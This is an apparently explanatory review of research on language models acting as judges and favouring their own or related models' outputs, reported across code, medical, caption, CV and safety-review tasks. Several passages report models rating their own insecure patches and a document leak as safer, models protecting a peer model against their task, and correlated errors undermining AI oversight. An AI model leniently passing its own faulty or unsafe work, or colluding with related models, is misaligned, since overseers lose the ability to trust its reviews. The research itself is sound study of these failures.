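Rubrics should leave a judge less room for personal taste. Pombal and colleagues tested this with 12 models, each acting as both generator and judge. The tasks checked by a program came from IFEval, which has 541 prompts that test instruction-following, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The researchers turned 5,685 of LiveCodeBench's hidden tests into rubric items, and the judge had to say whether the code would pass each one.

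They also used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with 48,562 rubric items, many of them subjective. HealthBench has no answer key, so they used the majority verdict of five judges from different model families as the reference.

In the table, a ratio above 1 means a judge wrongly passes its own failures more often than those of unrelated models. The last column shows how much the judge overrates itself on HealthBench's 100-point scale, relative to the reference and after correcting for the judge's general leniency.

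| Judge | Ratio on instructions | Ratio on code | Shift in its own HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | +4.6 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | −1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | +1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 | 1.71 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | +0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | −1.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.54 | +10.9 |

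On instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but only two of those results were statistically significant. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.48 to 2.53. The evidence is stronger on code, where eight judges were clearly above 1, even if GPT-5's exact figure is unreliable.

On HealthBench, seven judges overrated themselves and five underrated themselves. Gemma 3 4B, one of the two least accurate judges, had the largest shift. GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points, which matters more in practice because it could change the ranking of leading models with similar scores. Self-preference was stronger on items about communication or emergency referrals than on items about accuracy. It was also stronger on negative items, which describe a fault and deduct points if the judge finds it in the answer.

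Pombal and colleagues tested the open models in several judging formats on IFEval. Self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers than when they worked through a rubric, but a rubric had no clear advantage over a single overall score. More reasoning did not clearly reduce self-preference either. Between low and high reasoning effort, GPT-5's ratio went from 1.71 to 1.60 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.56 to 1.63, both well within the margin of error.

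Combining judges works better. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five judges from different families and measured how much the panel favoured each member's code. The ratio fell from 20.15 to 4.18 for GPT-5's code and from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. It also fell for Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 3 27B, but not for Qwen3 235B. On instructions, most ratios fell slightly, but none of the changes was significant.

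A panel of judges can't correct errors that most of its members share. On items that every generator had failed, the five judges' verdicts agreed more often than chance would predict. The correct verdict on all these items was "fail", so the agreement means the judges tended to pass the same wrong answers.

The analysis by Pombal and colleagues does not support their claim that the improvement comes mainly from accurate judges. It predicts the average of the members' individual ratios, not the ratio of the panel's joint verdict. It also finds higher ratios in panels with more accurate members, probably because accurate judges such as GPT-5 have high ratios themselves.

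### Image captions

Judges that handle images show a more uniform pattern. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026), 12 models wrote one-sentence captions for 4,500 images. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human-written captions for reference and once without, which produced about 1.29 million scores.

The researchers averaged the scores for each pair of judge and generator, then adjusted these averages in two steps. They first put all judges on the same scale, so that strict and lenient judges could be compared. Then, for each generator's captions, they measured how many standard deviations each judge's score was from the average of all 12 judges. A positive figure for a model's own captions means that the model rates them higher than the average judge does.

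All 12 models had positive bias scores, with and without reference captions. InternVL2.5-8B had the highest, at about 3.0 in both settings. With references, GPT-4o had one of the lowest, at 0.55. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 2.64. In one example of this bias, Gemini mistook some wood for beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who was not in the picture. Most judges scored the caption below their usual level, but Gemini gave it full marks.

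These figures show how unusual a judge's opinion of its own captions is compared with the other judges' opinions, not how many marks the bias adds. With 12 judges, the highest possible value is about 3.3. If the other judges agree closely, even a small difference in marks can produce a value near that limit. One outlying judge can also distort the result. Removing LLaVA-1.5, which had given Qwen2.5-VL-7B's captions exceptionally low scores, raised Qwen's figure from 0.49 to 0.93.

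Giving judges human captions for reference had no consistent effect. It lowered GPT-4o's figure from 1.08 to 0.55 but raised Gemini's from 1.84 to 2.64. A weighted combination of five models showed a weaker preference for any one generator than the individual models showed for themselves, and it matched human ratings about as well as GPT-4o alone.

### Screening CVs

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, studied hiring in which applicants use a language model to write and employers use one to select. They started with 2,245 CVs that people had written before language models were common. Each model wrote a new opening summary for every CV, based on the rest of the document. It then compared two summaries of the same person and picked the one it judged stronger.

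The design controls for quality in several ways. The models had to write summaries of 32 to 84 words, the range that covers the middle half of the human summaries by length. The two summaries appeared in random order. A regression adjusted for length, tone, grammar and overlap with the rest of the CV. For a smaller set of pairs, 18 people judged which summary was better.

After the regression, the five larger models preferred their own summaries to human ones by 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o had the largest gap, which means it would pick its own summary about 91 times in 100 when the measured features were equal. Those features can't capture everything that makes a summary good, but GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B still tended to choose their own summaries even when people had preferred the human one.

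The preference was much weaker against other models' summaries. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own by 12 points over GPT-4o's and 15.5 points over Llama's. Llama showed little preference, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. When Xu and colleagues used human judgments as the standard, none of these preferences was significant, although the samples were too small to rule out a large effect. Most of GPT-4o's 82-point gap is therefore probably a preference for machine-written summaries in general.

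To estimate the effect on applicants, the researchers simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each of the five candidates in a round appeared twice, once with the human summary and once with the judge's own. The judge chose four of the ten CVs, so an unbiased judge would pick two of each kind on average. Depending on the occupation, CVs with the judge's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. The gap was widest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

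The size of this advantage is unclear. If the 60% is a ratio, the machine-written versions took about 2.5 of the four places. If it is a gap in percentage points, which is what "more likely" means elsewhere in the paper, they took more than three. The simulation also had no CVs written by a different model, so it can't show that applicants need the same model as the employer. Any capable model might give them a similar advantage.

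Xu and colleagues tested two remedies. Telling the judge to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text cut the gap from 82 to 61 points for GPT-4o and from 79 to 30 for Llama. Adding two small Llama models and taking a majority vote cut GPT-4o's gap further, to 30 points. The vote may do this largely by adding noise, since adding two judges that chose at random would halve any gap, taking GPT-4o's from 82 to 41 points. One of the two added models, Llama 3.2 3B, was right only 51% of the time in Yang and colleagues' test of judging ability.

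### A preference for machine text

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, directly tested the broader preference for machine-written text. They asked models to choose between two products or two research papers, one described by a person and the other by a language model. On average, the models chose the item with the machine-written description more often than people did.

An earlier version of the study, *AI-AI Bias* (2024), gives results for 109 products and 100 papers. With one version of the writing prompt, GPT-4 chose the product with GPT-4's description 88% of the time. Meta's Llama 3 70B did so 89% of the time, and Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B did so 95% of the time. This is not self-preference, since models from other developers chose GPT-4's text at least as often as GPT-4 did.

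Both descriptions in a pair referred to the same product, so the choice should not have depended on the writing. Research assistants who did not know the source chose GPT-4's version only 28% of the time, which makes it unlikely that GPT-4's descriptions were better. For paper abstracts, the assistants chose GPT-4's version 60% of the time, and GPT-4 itself chose it 77% of the time. Laurito and colleagues consider the abstract results inconclusive, because GPT-4 may write better abstracts than the papers' authors.

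## What happens when the judge knows or is told who wrote the answer

Most tests of self-preference use unlabelled answers, so any favouritism has to come from cues in the text. Other experiments keep the answer the same, or nearly the same, and change what the judge can tell about its author.

### Recognising one's own text

Panickssery and colleagues proposed that judges prefer their own text because they recognise it. They used summaries of 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets: XSUM, which has one-sentence summaries, and CNN/DailyMail, which has summaries made up of three or four short highlights. In one test, a model received two summaries and had to identify which one it had written. In another, it received one summary and had to answer yes or no to whether it had written it.

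When shown two summaries, all three models picked out their own more often than chance overall, and GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. Llama 2 could distinguish its own summaries from human ones but not from those of the GPT models. When shown a single summary, only GPT-4 could tell authors apart to any useful degree, and it tended to say it hadn't written a summary, even when it had.

Newer models are also bad at recognizing their own writing when shown a single text. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, had ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, each write 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Every model then said whether it had written each text. The models averaged 82% accuracy on the short texts and 72% on the long ones, below the 90% they would have scored by always answering "no". When they had to pick the author from a list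 of all ten, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the same as chance. On the long texts, 98% of their guesses went to GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of the texts.

Some of these failures have little to do with recognising a style. GPT-5's reasoning included a rule against claiming authorship without certainty, and it excluded GPT-5 from the list on the premise that the model had not been released. Slight familiarity could still sway a judge comparing two answers, even if the judge is uncertain who wrote them or doesn't know its own name. Recognition could therefore influence blind comparisons, but the results make it less likely that judges knowingly favour their own answers in them.

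### Training a judge to recognise itself

To test whether recognition causes self-preference, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using pairs from 500 articles labelled to show which summary the model had written. Their recognition accuracy rose above 90%. The researchers then measured the models' preferences on the other 500 articles. The more confidently a version of a model identified its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, and the relation was nearly linear. It also held when the models were trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

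Fine-tuning might have changed the preferences for some unrelated reason, so the researchers trained further versions on other tasks. Some learned to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one. Others learned to answer "1" every time or to answer at random. All of these versions fell on the same line. The researchers also checked whether fine-tuning had improved the models' summaries, which would have justified a stronger preference. On average, judges slightly preferred the summaries written before fine-tuning.

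Panickssery and colleagues describe this as evidence for a causal link, not proof. Their controls don't rule out at least one other explanation. The recognition and preference questions had almost the same wording, and both asked for "1" or "2". A model trained to reply with the number of its own summary might keep doing so when asked which summary is better, and none of the control tasks trained that habit. Fine-tuning also made the models more confident in general, which pushed both scores away from the midpoint and may have contributed to the linear trend in the results.

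### Text the judge finds predictable

A rival account needs no recognition. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges like text they find predictable, and that a model's own text is usually the most predictable to it. The standard measure is perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i)\Bigr)$$

Here $t_1$ to $t_n$ are the words or word fragments of the text, and $p(t_i)$ is the probability the model assigns to $t_i$ given the text before it. If every probability is one quarter, the perplexity is 4. More predictable text has a lower perplexity.

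Wataoka and colleagues had eight models judge pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, where visitors had already voted on which answer was better. They measured bias as how much more often a judge agreed with the visitors when they had preferred the judge's own answer than when they had preferred the other one. GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time in the first case and 42.5% in the second, a bias of 0.52. This probably overstates the favouritism. Visitors preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, so if even one vote in twenty went to the worse answer, about 100 of the other 278 votes would be mistakes.

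The researchers then grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Within each group, they compared how often the judge and the visitors picked the first answer. Four of the six open models favoured predictable answers more strongly than people did. For most of the models, the pattern was about the same whether or not they had written one of the answers, which suggests that authorship added little once predictability was taken into account. In later tests, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also preferred predictable text more strongly than people did.

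Wataoka and colleagues could not test whether predictability explains the self-preference of GPT-4, which had by far the largest bias, because they could not obtain its perplexities. One of the four models that favoured predictable text, the open model oasst-pythia-12b, slightly underrated its own answers even though they were more predictable to it than other models' answers. Favouring predictable text therefore doesn't always lead to self-preference. The study also measured perplexity without manipulating it, so some other feature of predictable text could be responsible.

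### Disguising the author

If judges favor their own answers partly because they recognize them, disguising the answers should reduce the bias. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) tested this on 2,086 multiple-choice questions about long passages of fiction and magazine writing. Each model chose an option and gave a reason. Five models then judged pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, in both orders. The researchers dropped any verdict that changed with the order.

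When the judge's own answer was wrong, judges tended to prefer the answers they also identified as their own, with a correlation of 0.63 over more than 6,600 comparisons. This is weaker evidence for the recognition account than it seems, because the two answers in each pair gave different options. A judge that still rated its wrong option as correct could, on that basis, both prefer the answer that gave that option and identify it as its own.

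In the first disguise, an outside model replaced just two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, for example in the reason given for choosing an option. All five judges became better at rejecting their own wrong answers, and so did four more models that Mahbub and Feng tested later. The table shows the results for those four.

| Judge | Rejects its own wrong answer: before | After | Recognises its own answer: before | After |
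|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The gains are between 3 and 7 percentage points, so most of the harmful preference remains. The table fits the recognition account poorly. Mistral Small almost never identified its own answers, yet it favoured its own wrong answers about as often as GPT-OSS 20B, which identified its own three times out of four. Mistral Small also gained the most from the disguise, although its recognition hardly changed.

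Damage to the answers probably doesn't explain the gains. The same edits had a much smaller effect on judges that had written neither answer, and human annotators who compared 500 answers before and after editing found no difference in quality. Across all pairs with one correct answer, including those where the judge was right to prefer its own, the disguise raised accuracy for six of the nine models but lowered it for some, including DeepSeek-V3, which fell by 2.8 points.

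Mahbub and Feng also tried restyling code without changing its output. With two Llama 70B models as judges and six opponents each, accuracy on the harmful cases rose in eight of the twelve pairings and stayed the same in four.

When Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase its opponent's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style, recognition and harmful self-preference both increased. They had expected this fuller disguise to work better. They concluded that without differences in style, the judge picks the answer it agrees with.

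A reader of a forum post by Panickssery and colleagues had suggested a similar mechanism. To grade an answer, a judge in effect answers the question itself and compares the two answers. Copies of one model tend to give the same answer, so they tend to mark each other correct. Hiding who wrote an answer cannot remove this agreement unless it also changes what the answer claims.

Shared belief explains why the bias persists after paraphrasing but not why it grows, since giving the opponent's answer the judge's style should, if anything, have helped the opponent. Paraphrasing may have weakened the opponent's reasoning. The human quality check covered only the synonym swaps, so it would not have caught this.

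In a final test, Mahbub and Feng put style and belief in conflict by pairing each model's chosen option with a reason written by the other model. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the opponent's correct option when they had written the reason for it themselves. They may have favored their own style, but stronger models may also write more convincing reasons.

### Labels that name the author

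Labels allow a cleaner test because researchers can change the stated author without changing the answer. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on pairs of XSUM summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary labeled as their own. Swapping labels made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail or for Llama 2.

Saraf and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, put true and false model names on texts by ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Judges scored texts 8 to 10 percentage points higher for informativeness when a false label named the judge as the author. The models' reputations also affected scores. The name "Claude" tended to raise scores from all the judges, and "Gemini" tended to lower them, even when Gemini was the judge.

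*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* used labels without model names to separate the effect of authorship from that of reputation. Ten judges, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded sets of story constraints on a seven-point scale. For each judge, the researchers matched 40 sets it had selected with 40 selected by other models that it had scored almost equally in the blind test. The judge then graded every set twice, once labeled as its own and once as another language model's.

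Labelling a selection as the judge's own rather than another model's raised its average score by 0.43 points, from about 4.5 to about 4.9. The effect was the same whether or not the label was true.

All ten judges gave higher scores to answers labeled as their own than to answers labeled as another model's. Compared with their scores for unlabeled answers, six judges raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for "own" answers, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for "other" answers. Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, but lowered scores for "other" answers more.

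The researchers repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals, after another model had rewritten them all in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. The effect was smaller than in the original experiment. Because feasibility fell, the label must have done more than make judges generous. They seem to have read the same proposal as bolder and harder to carry out.

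A judge can recognize its own name on an answer only if it knows what it is called. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found that models don't always know this. On OpenAI's public website, GPT-4o paired its own name with positive words and its competitors' names with negative ones. The preference disappeared in OpenAI's API, which omits the website's instructions telling the model that it is ChatGPT.

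Lehr and colleagues told GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash that each was either itself or a competitor, then asked for advice on security software, a hospital chatbot and a job candidate who had praised one of the models. In 20 of 24 tests, the models gave higher ratings to the option linked to their assigned identity. When told that it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated the safety of a GPT-powered hospital chatbot at 4.77 out of 7 and a Gemini-powered one at 4.61. When told that it was Gemini, it rated the GPT-powered chatbot at 4.57 and the Gemini-powered one at 5.12.

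The models might have been playing the role they were given. Lehr and colleagues argue against this, noting that telling the models to be neutral hardly changed the results, but a model could follow that instruction and still answer in character. The experiment also measured attitudes to products and people associated with a model, and those attitudes may not carry over to grading answers.

### Placing the answer in the judge's own turn

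An AI coding agent that reviews its own work doesn't need to be told who wrote the code, because the conversation already shows that the agent did. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether this changes the review. The ten models in their ranking were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B.

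The models wrote patches for real software issues from a benchmark called SWE-bench, whose tests show whether a patch works. A judge then rated each patch in one of three settings:

- In the baseline, the patch appears in a user's message in a new conversation.
- In the previous-turn setting, the patch appears as the judge's own earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating.
- In the same-turn setting, the model writes the patch and rates it in a single reply.

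The researchers measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn setting and 0.89 in the same-turn setting. This means the judge would rank a failing patch above a working one about 1 time in 100 in a new conversation, and about 11 times in 100 when it rated the patch in the same reply. Ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones, which made the two harder to tell apart.

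In a second experiment, on security, the researchers hid comments in the code that encouraged unsafe practices and kept only the patches in which the model had followed them. In one setting, a judge was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the judge's own. The ratio alone doesn't show how many insecure patches the judge approved, since it could describe a rise from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%.

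In a simulated office where an AI assistant could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

For code, the effect depended on both who really wrote the patch and where it appeared in the conversation. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches presented as its own earlier work, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. Real authorship alone also had little effect. According to a reply in the online discussion of *Self-Attribution Bias*, judges in new conversations were barely more lenient towards their own patches than towards other models'. Khullar and colleagues infer that a model somehow recognises its own work. Predictability could also contribute, since a model's own patch is one it was likely to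 write at that point in the conversation.

The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. An earlier paper, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports that when models were forced to click a phishing link, they then rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation. The models had not chosen the action, but it still appeared in the conversation as their own.

Varying the amount of reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias, but moving the patch to a new conversation largely avoids it. Developers could easily miss the bias if they test a judge only on a fixed set of other models' work, where it is often weak or absent.

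### When the stated author makes little difference

Khullar and colleagues also tried telling the judge explicitly who had written a patch. In a new conversation, ratings of the same patch usually stayed within half a point out of ten, whether the prompt named the judge as the author, named another model or named no one.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, found an even smaller effect in a related test. In their method, a judge checks its first verdict for a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, and then reconsiders. To test whether a judge would defend a verdict because it was its own, the researchers described the same verdict to Claude Opus 4.6 either as its own or as another model's. Final accuracy differed by at most 0.8 percentage points, or four of 500 cases, on any of the seven types of bias tested.

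This result is compatible with a strong self-attribution bias, because the two experiments changed different things. Yin and colleagues changed the stated author of a verdict, while the answers stayed the same and were not presented as the judge's own. They also told the judge in words who had written the verdict, and that kind of cue had little effect on code ratings. The judge saw only which option the earlier verdict had chosen, not the reasoning, so it had little of its own writing to recognise. Accuracy was already above 96% for four of the seven biases, which left little room for the framing to matter.

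The 0.43-point effect of labels on story constraints is harder to reconcile, since those labels were also just words. The kind of task may explain the difference, because a judge can check code and factual answers but has little besides the label to rely on when rating how original a set of story constraints is. The model matters too. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in which Claude models rated transcripts after being told that Claude had written them. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview shifted by less than 0.2 points out of 10, while the older Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism. No study has yet varied the task, the model and the type of cue together, so their separate effects remain uncertain.

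### Leniency without intent

Khullar and colleagues consider it very unlikely that the models in their study were scheming. The lenient reviews could still have the same consequences as deliberate collusion, because a judge that is lenient toward its own insecure code may approve it whatever the cause. Deliberate leniency is also still possible, since *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 conference paper, found that current models sometimes act to protect another model even when this conflicts with their assigned task.

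## Judges that share a family or training data with the author

Using a different model as the judge can reduce self-preference, and a leaderboard can do this by leaving its judge out of the rankings. But a judge from the author's developer, or one trained on the same data, may share many of the author's preferences and miss many of the same errors, so changing the judge may remove only part of the bias.

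### Family preference

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured how much judges favour answers from their own model family, using four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family supplied one answer to each of 194 prompts. Four judges, one per family, then compared every pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 verdicts. In the main experiment, no judge evaluated its own answers. An answer scored 1 if the judge chose it in both orders, 0 if the judge chose the other answer both times, and 0.5 if the choice changed with the order.

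It is tempting to measure bias by comparing the score a judge gives its own family with the scores it gives the others. On that measure, the Qwen judge looked heavily biased (16 points out of 100) and the Yi judge looked fair (−0.4 points), mainly because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. Awuni and colleagues instead compared the scores that different judges gave to the same family:

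$$\text{lift}_f=P(f,f)-\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j\neq f}P(j,f)$$

Here $P(j,f)$ is the average score that the judge from family $j$ gives to answers from family $f$. The quality of the answers cancels out, as in the ranking test by Ansari and colleagues.

| Family | Score from its own family's judge | Average score from the other judges | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
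| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 |

The average lift is 6.7 percentage points, but part of it again comes from the other judges' bias toward their own families. If all four were equally biased, each would add 5 points to its own family.

Adjusting for answer length, style and estimated quality did not shrink the family effect. Those quality estimates came from the same judges, so the researchers also asked people to compare 400 pairs. Two annotators agreed on 266 of them, and adding their verdicts to the regression left the effect almost unchanged. With this much disagreement, the human comparison could still miss small differences in quality.

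The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Judges reversed their choice in 55.4% of pairs when the order changed, and Gemma did so in 78.8%. Random choices would reverse 50% of the time, so some judges were largely choosing by position. Reversals count as ties, which hides any family preference in those pairs. Among pairs with a stable choice, the lift was 21.1 points, but that subset gives extra weight to judges that reversed less often, especially Qwen.

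A rerun with the smaller model from each family as judge gave a lift of 6.6 points. This result may be weaker support than it looks. The rerun used the same answers as before, and each family had only two models in the study, so the smaller models were probably judging their own answers.

Awuni and colleagues also measured how predictable the first 400 characters of each answer were to each judge. A typical token (a word or word fragment) had a probability of about one half if a model from the judge's family had written the text and one quarter if not. Adding this measure to the regression cut the family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. Sharing a family with the judge multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.35 before the adjustment and by 1.12 after it.

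The 61% can't be read as the share of the bias that predictability causes, because shared training data could make a related model's text both more predictable and more appealing to the judge, and adding a variable to this type of regression can change the other coefficients for purely mathematical reasons. The result still extends Wataoka and colleagues' account of self-preference to text by related models.

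### Preference leakage

A judge can also have relatives at other companies. Suppose a developer uses GPT-4o to write training answers for a small model, then uses GPT-4o to grade that model. The small model has learned GPT-4o's habits, and the judge may reward them. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, named this problem and distinguished three relationships between the judge and the model that wrote the training data:

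- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, through fine-tuning or by learning from its output.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

To measure the effect, the researchers had three "teacher" models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answer 30,000 prompts. They then fine-tuned a separate "student" copy of Mistral 7B and of Qwen2.5 14B on each teacher's answers, starting from versions without instruction training so that the students would not already have picked up another model's style. The students answered questions from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and the teachers judged pairs of answers from students of different teachers.

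For teachers $i$ and $j$, let $W(i,j)$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to $i$'s student. The leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W(i,i)-A(i,j)}{A(i,j)}+\frac{W(j,j)-A(j,i)}{A(j,i)}\right],\qquad A(i,j)=\frac{W(i,i)+W(i,j)}{2}$$

If a teacher gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the rival teacher gives that student 40%, the average is 50%, and the first teacher's figure is 20% above it. If the same holds for the other student, the score is 20%. A difference in quality between the students doesn't by itself make the score positive.

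With Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. With Qwen students, the same pairs scored 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7%. All the large values involve Gemini, but the score describes a pair of judges, so it can't show which of them is biased. The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama may only mean that their preferences are so similar that each rates the other's student as highly as its own.

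Li and colleagues compared the kinds of relationship using only the GPT-4o and Gemini pair and Mistral students.

| Relationship | Arrangement | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | The judges wrote the training answers | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | The judges' students wrote the training answers for new students | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, new prompts | As above, with different prompts | 22.3% |
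| Same family, close versions | GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged | 8.9% |
| Same family, distant versions | GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judged | 2.8% |

The preference was almost as strong after an extra generation of students. It was much smaller when the judge was only from the teacher's family. But the 2.8% score may overstate the benefit of choosing a more distantly related judge, because GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 are weaker judges and random verdicts push the score toward zero.

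The training method mattered too. When students learned from a teacher's preferences between answers through DPO, the score was 5.2% instead of 23.6%. Leakage also rose with the teacher's share of the training data, with no safe threshold.

The judges favoured their students even though they mostly did no better than guessing when asked to identify them. A small classifier trained for the purpose could tell the three teachers' students apart 82.4% of the time, so the students' answers did carry traces of their teachers. In a later test with a newer Gemini as judge, rewriting the answers to remove those traces of style cut the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%.

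### Models that make the same mistakes

Models with no known connection can still agree on wrong answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of this overlap called CAPA. Raw agreement is a poor guide, because two very accurate models will agree on most questions simply by being right. CAPA measures agreement beyond what their accuracy predicts:

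$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=a_1a_2+\frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{m-1}$$

The observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the probability that the two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question, averaged over all questions. It is calculated from the probabilities the models assign to each option, so a confident choice and a near tie count differently. The values $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct option, and $m$ is the number of options. The expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is how often the models would agree if their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options.

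Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 five-option questions correctly, with full confidence. Both are right on 84, and they give the same wrong answer on 4. They agree on 88% of questions, against 81.25% expected by chance, so $\kappa_p = (0.88 - 0.8125)/(1 - 0.8125) = 0.36$. A value of 0 means no more agreement than independent models would show, and 1 means complete agreement.

Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. The 8,707 questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The researchers measured accuracy and similarity from the models' answers to multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges were more likely to mark an answer right if it came from a model similar to themselves. After the researchers controlled for each tested model's accuracy, similarity and the judge's score still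 had a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B, although Qwen2.5-7B scored lower on the multiple-choice version (41% versus 51%).

Shared mistakes could produce this result without a preference for familiar prose or an intent to collude. The study can't prove that similarity is the cause, because no one knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its ability.

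Models from different developers may also make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 open models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups, on both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. If the trend has continued since early 2025, choosing a judge from another developer now gives less independence than it did then.

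### When a second family helps

A different family can still make a better checker. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied systems in which one model keeps writing answers until a judge accepts one. They measured the benefit as

$$\text{gain}=\text{share of accepted answers that are right}-\text{share of all answers that are right}$$

Suppose an author is right 60% of the time, and a judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Of 100 answers, the judge accepts 54 right and 12 wrong, so 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points over the author's own accuracy. If the judge accepts 60% of the wrong answers instead, the gain falls to 9 points.

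The main comparison covered 21 models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families on nine sets of problems, including maths, Sudoku and factual questions. Models that solved more problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or others in their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Gains from judging were smallest when models judged themselves, somewhat larger within a family and largest across families. They were also smaller when the author's and judge's answers were more alike.

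Some of the advantage may arise because Qwen3 and DeepSeek models often check their work while solving a problem, rather than from bias. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3 answers and 73% of DeepSeek answers, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. When a model has already checked its work, a second check by the same model may find little more.

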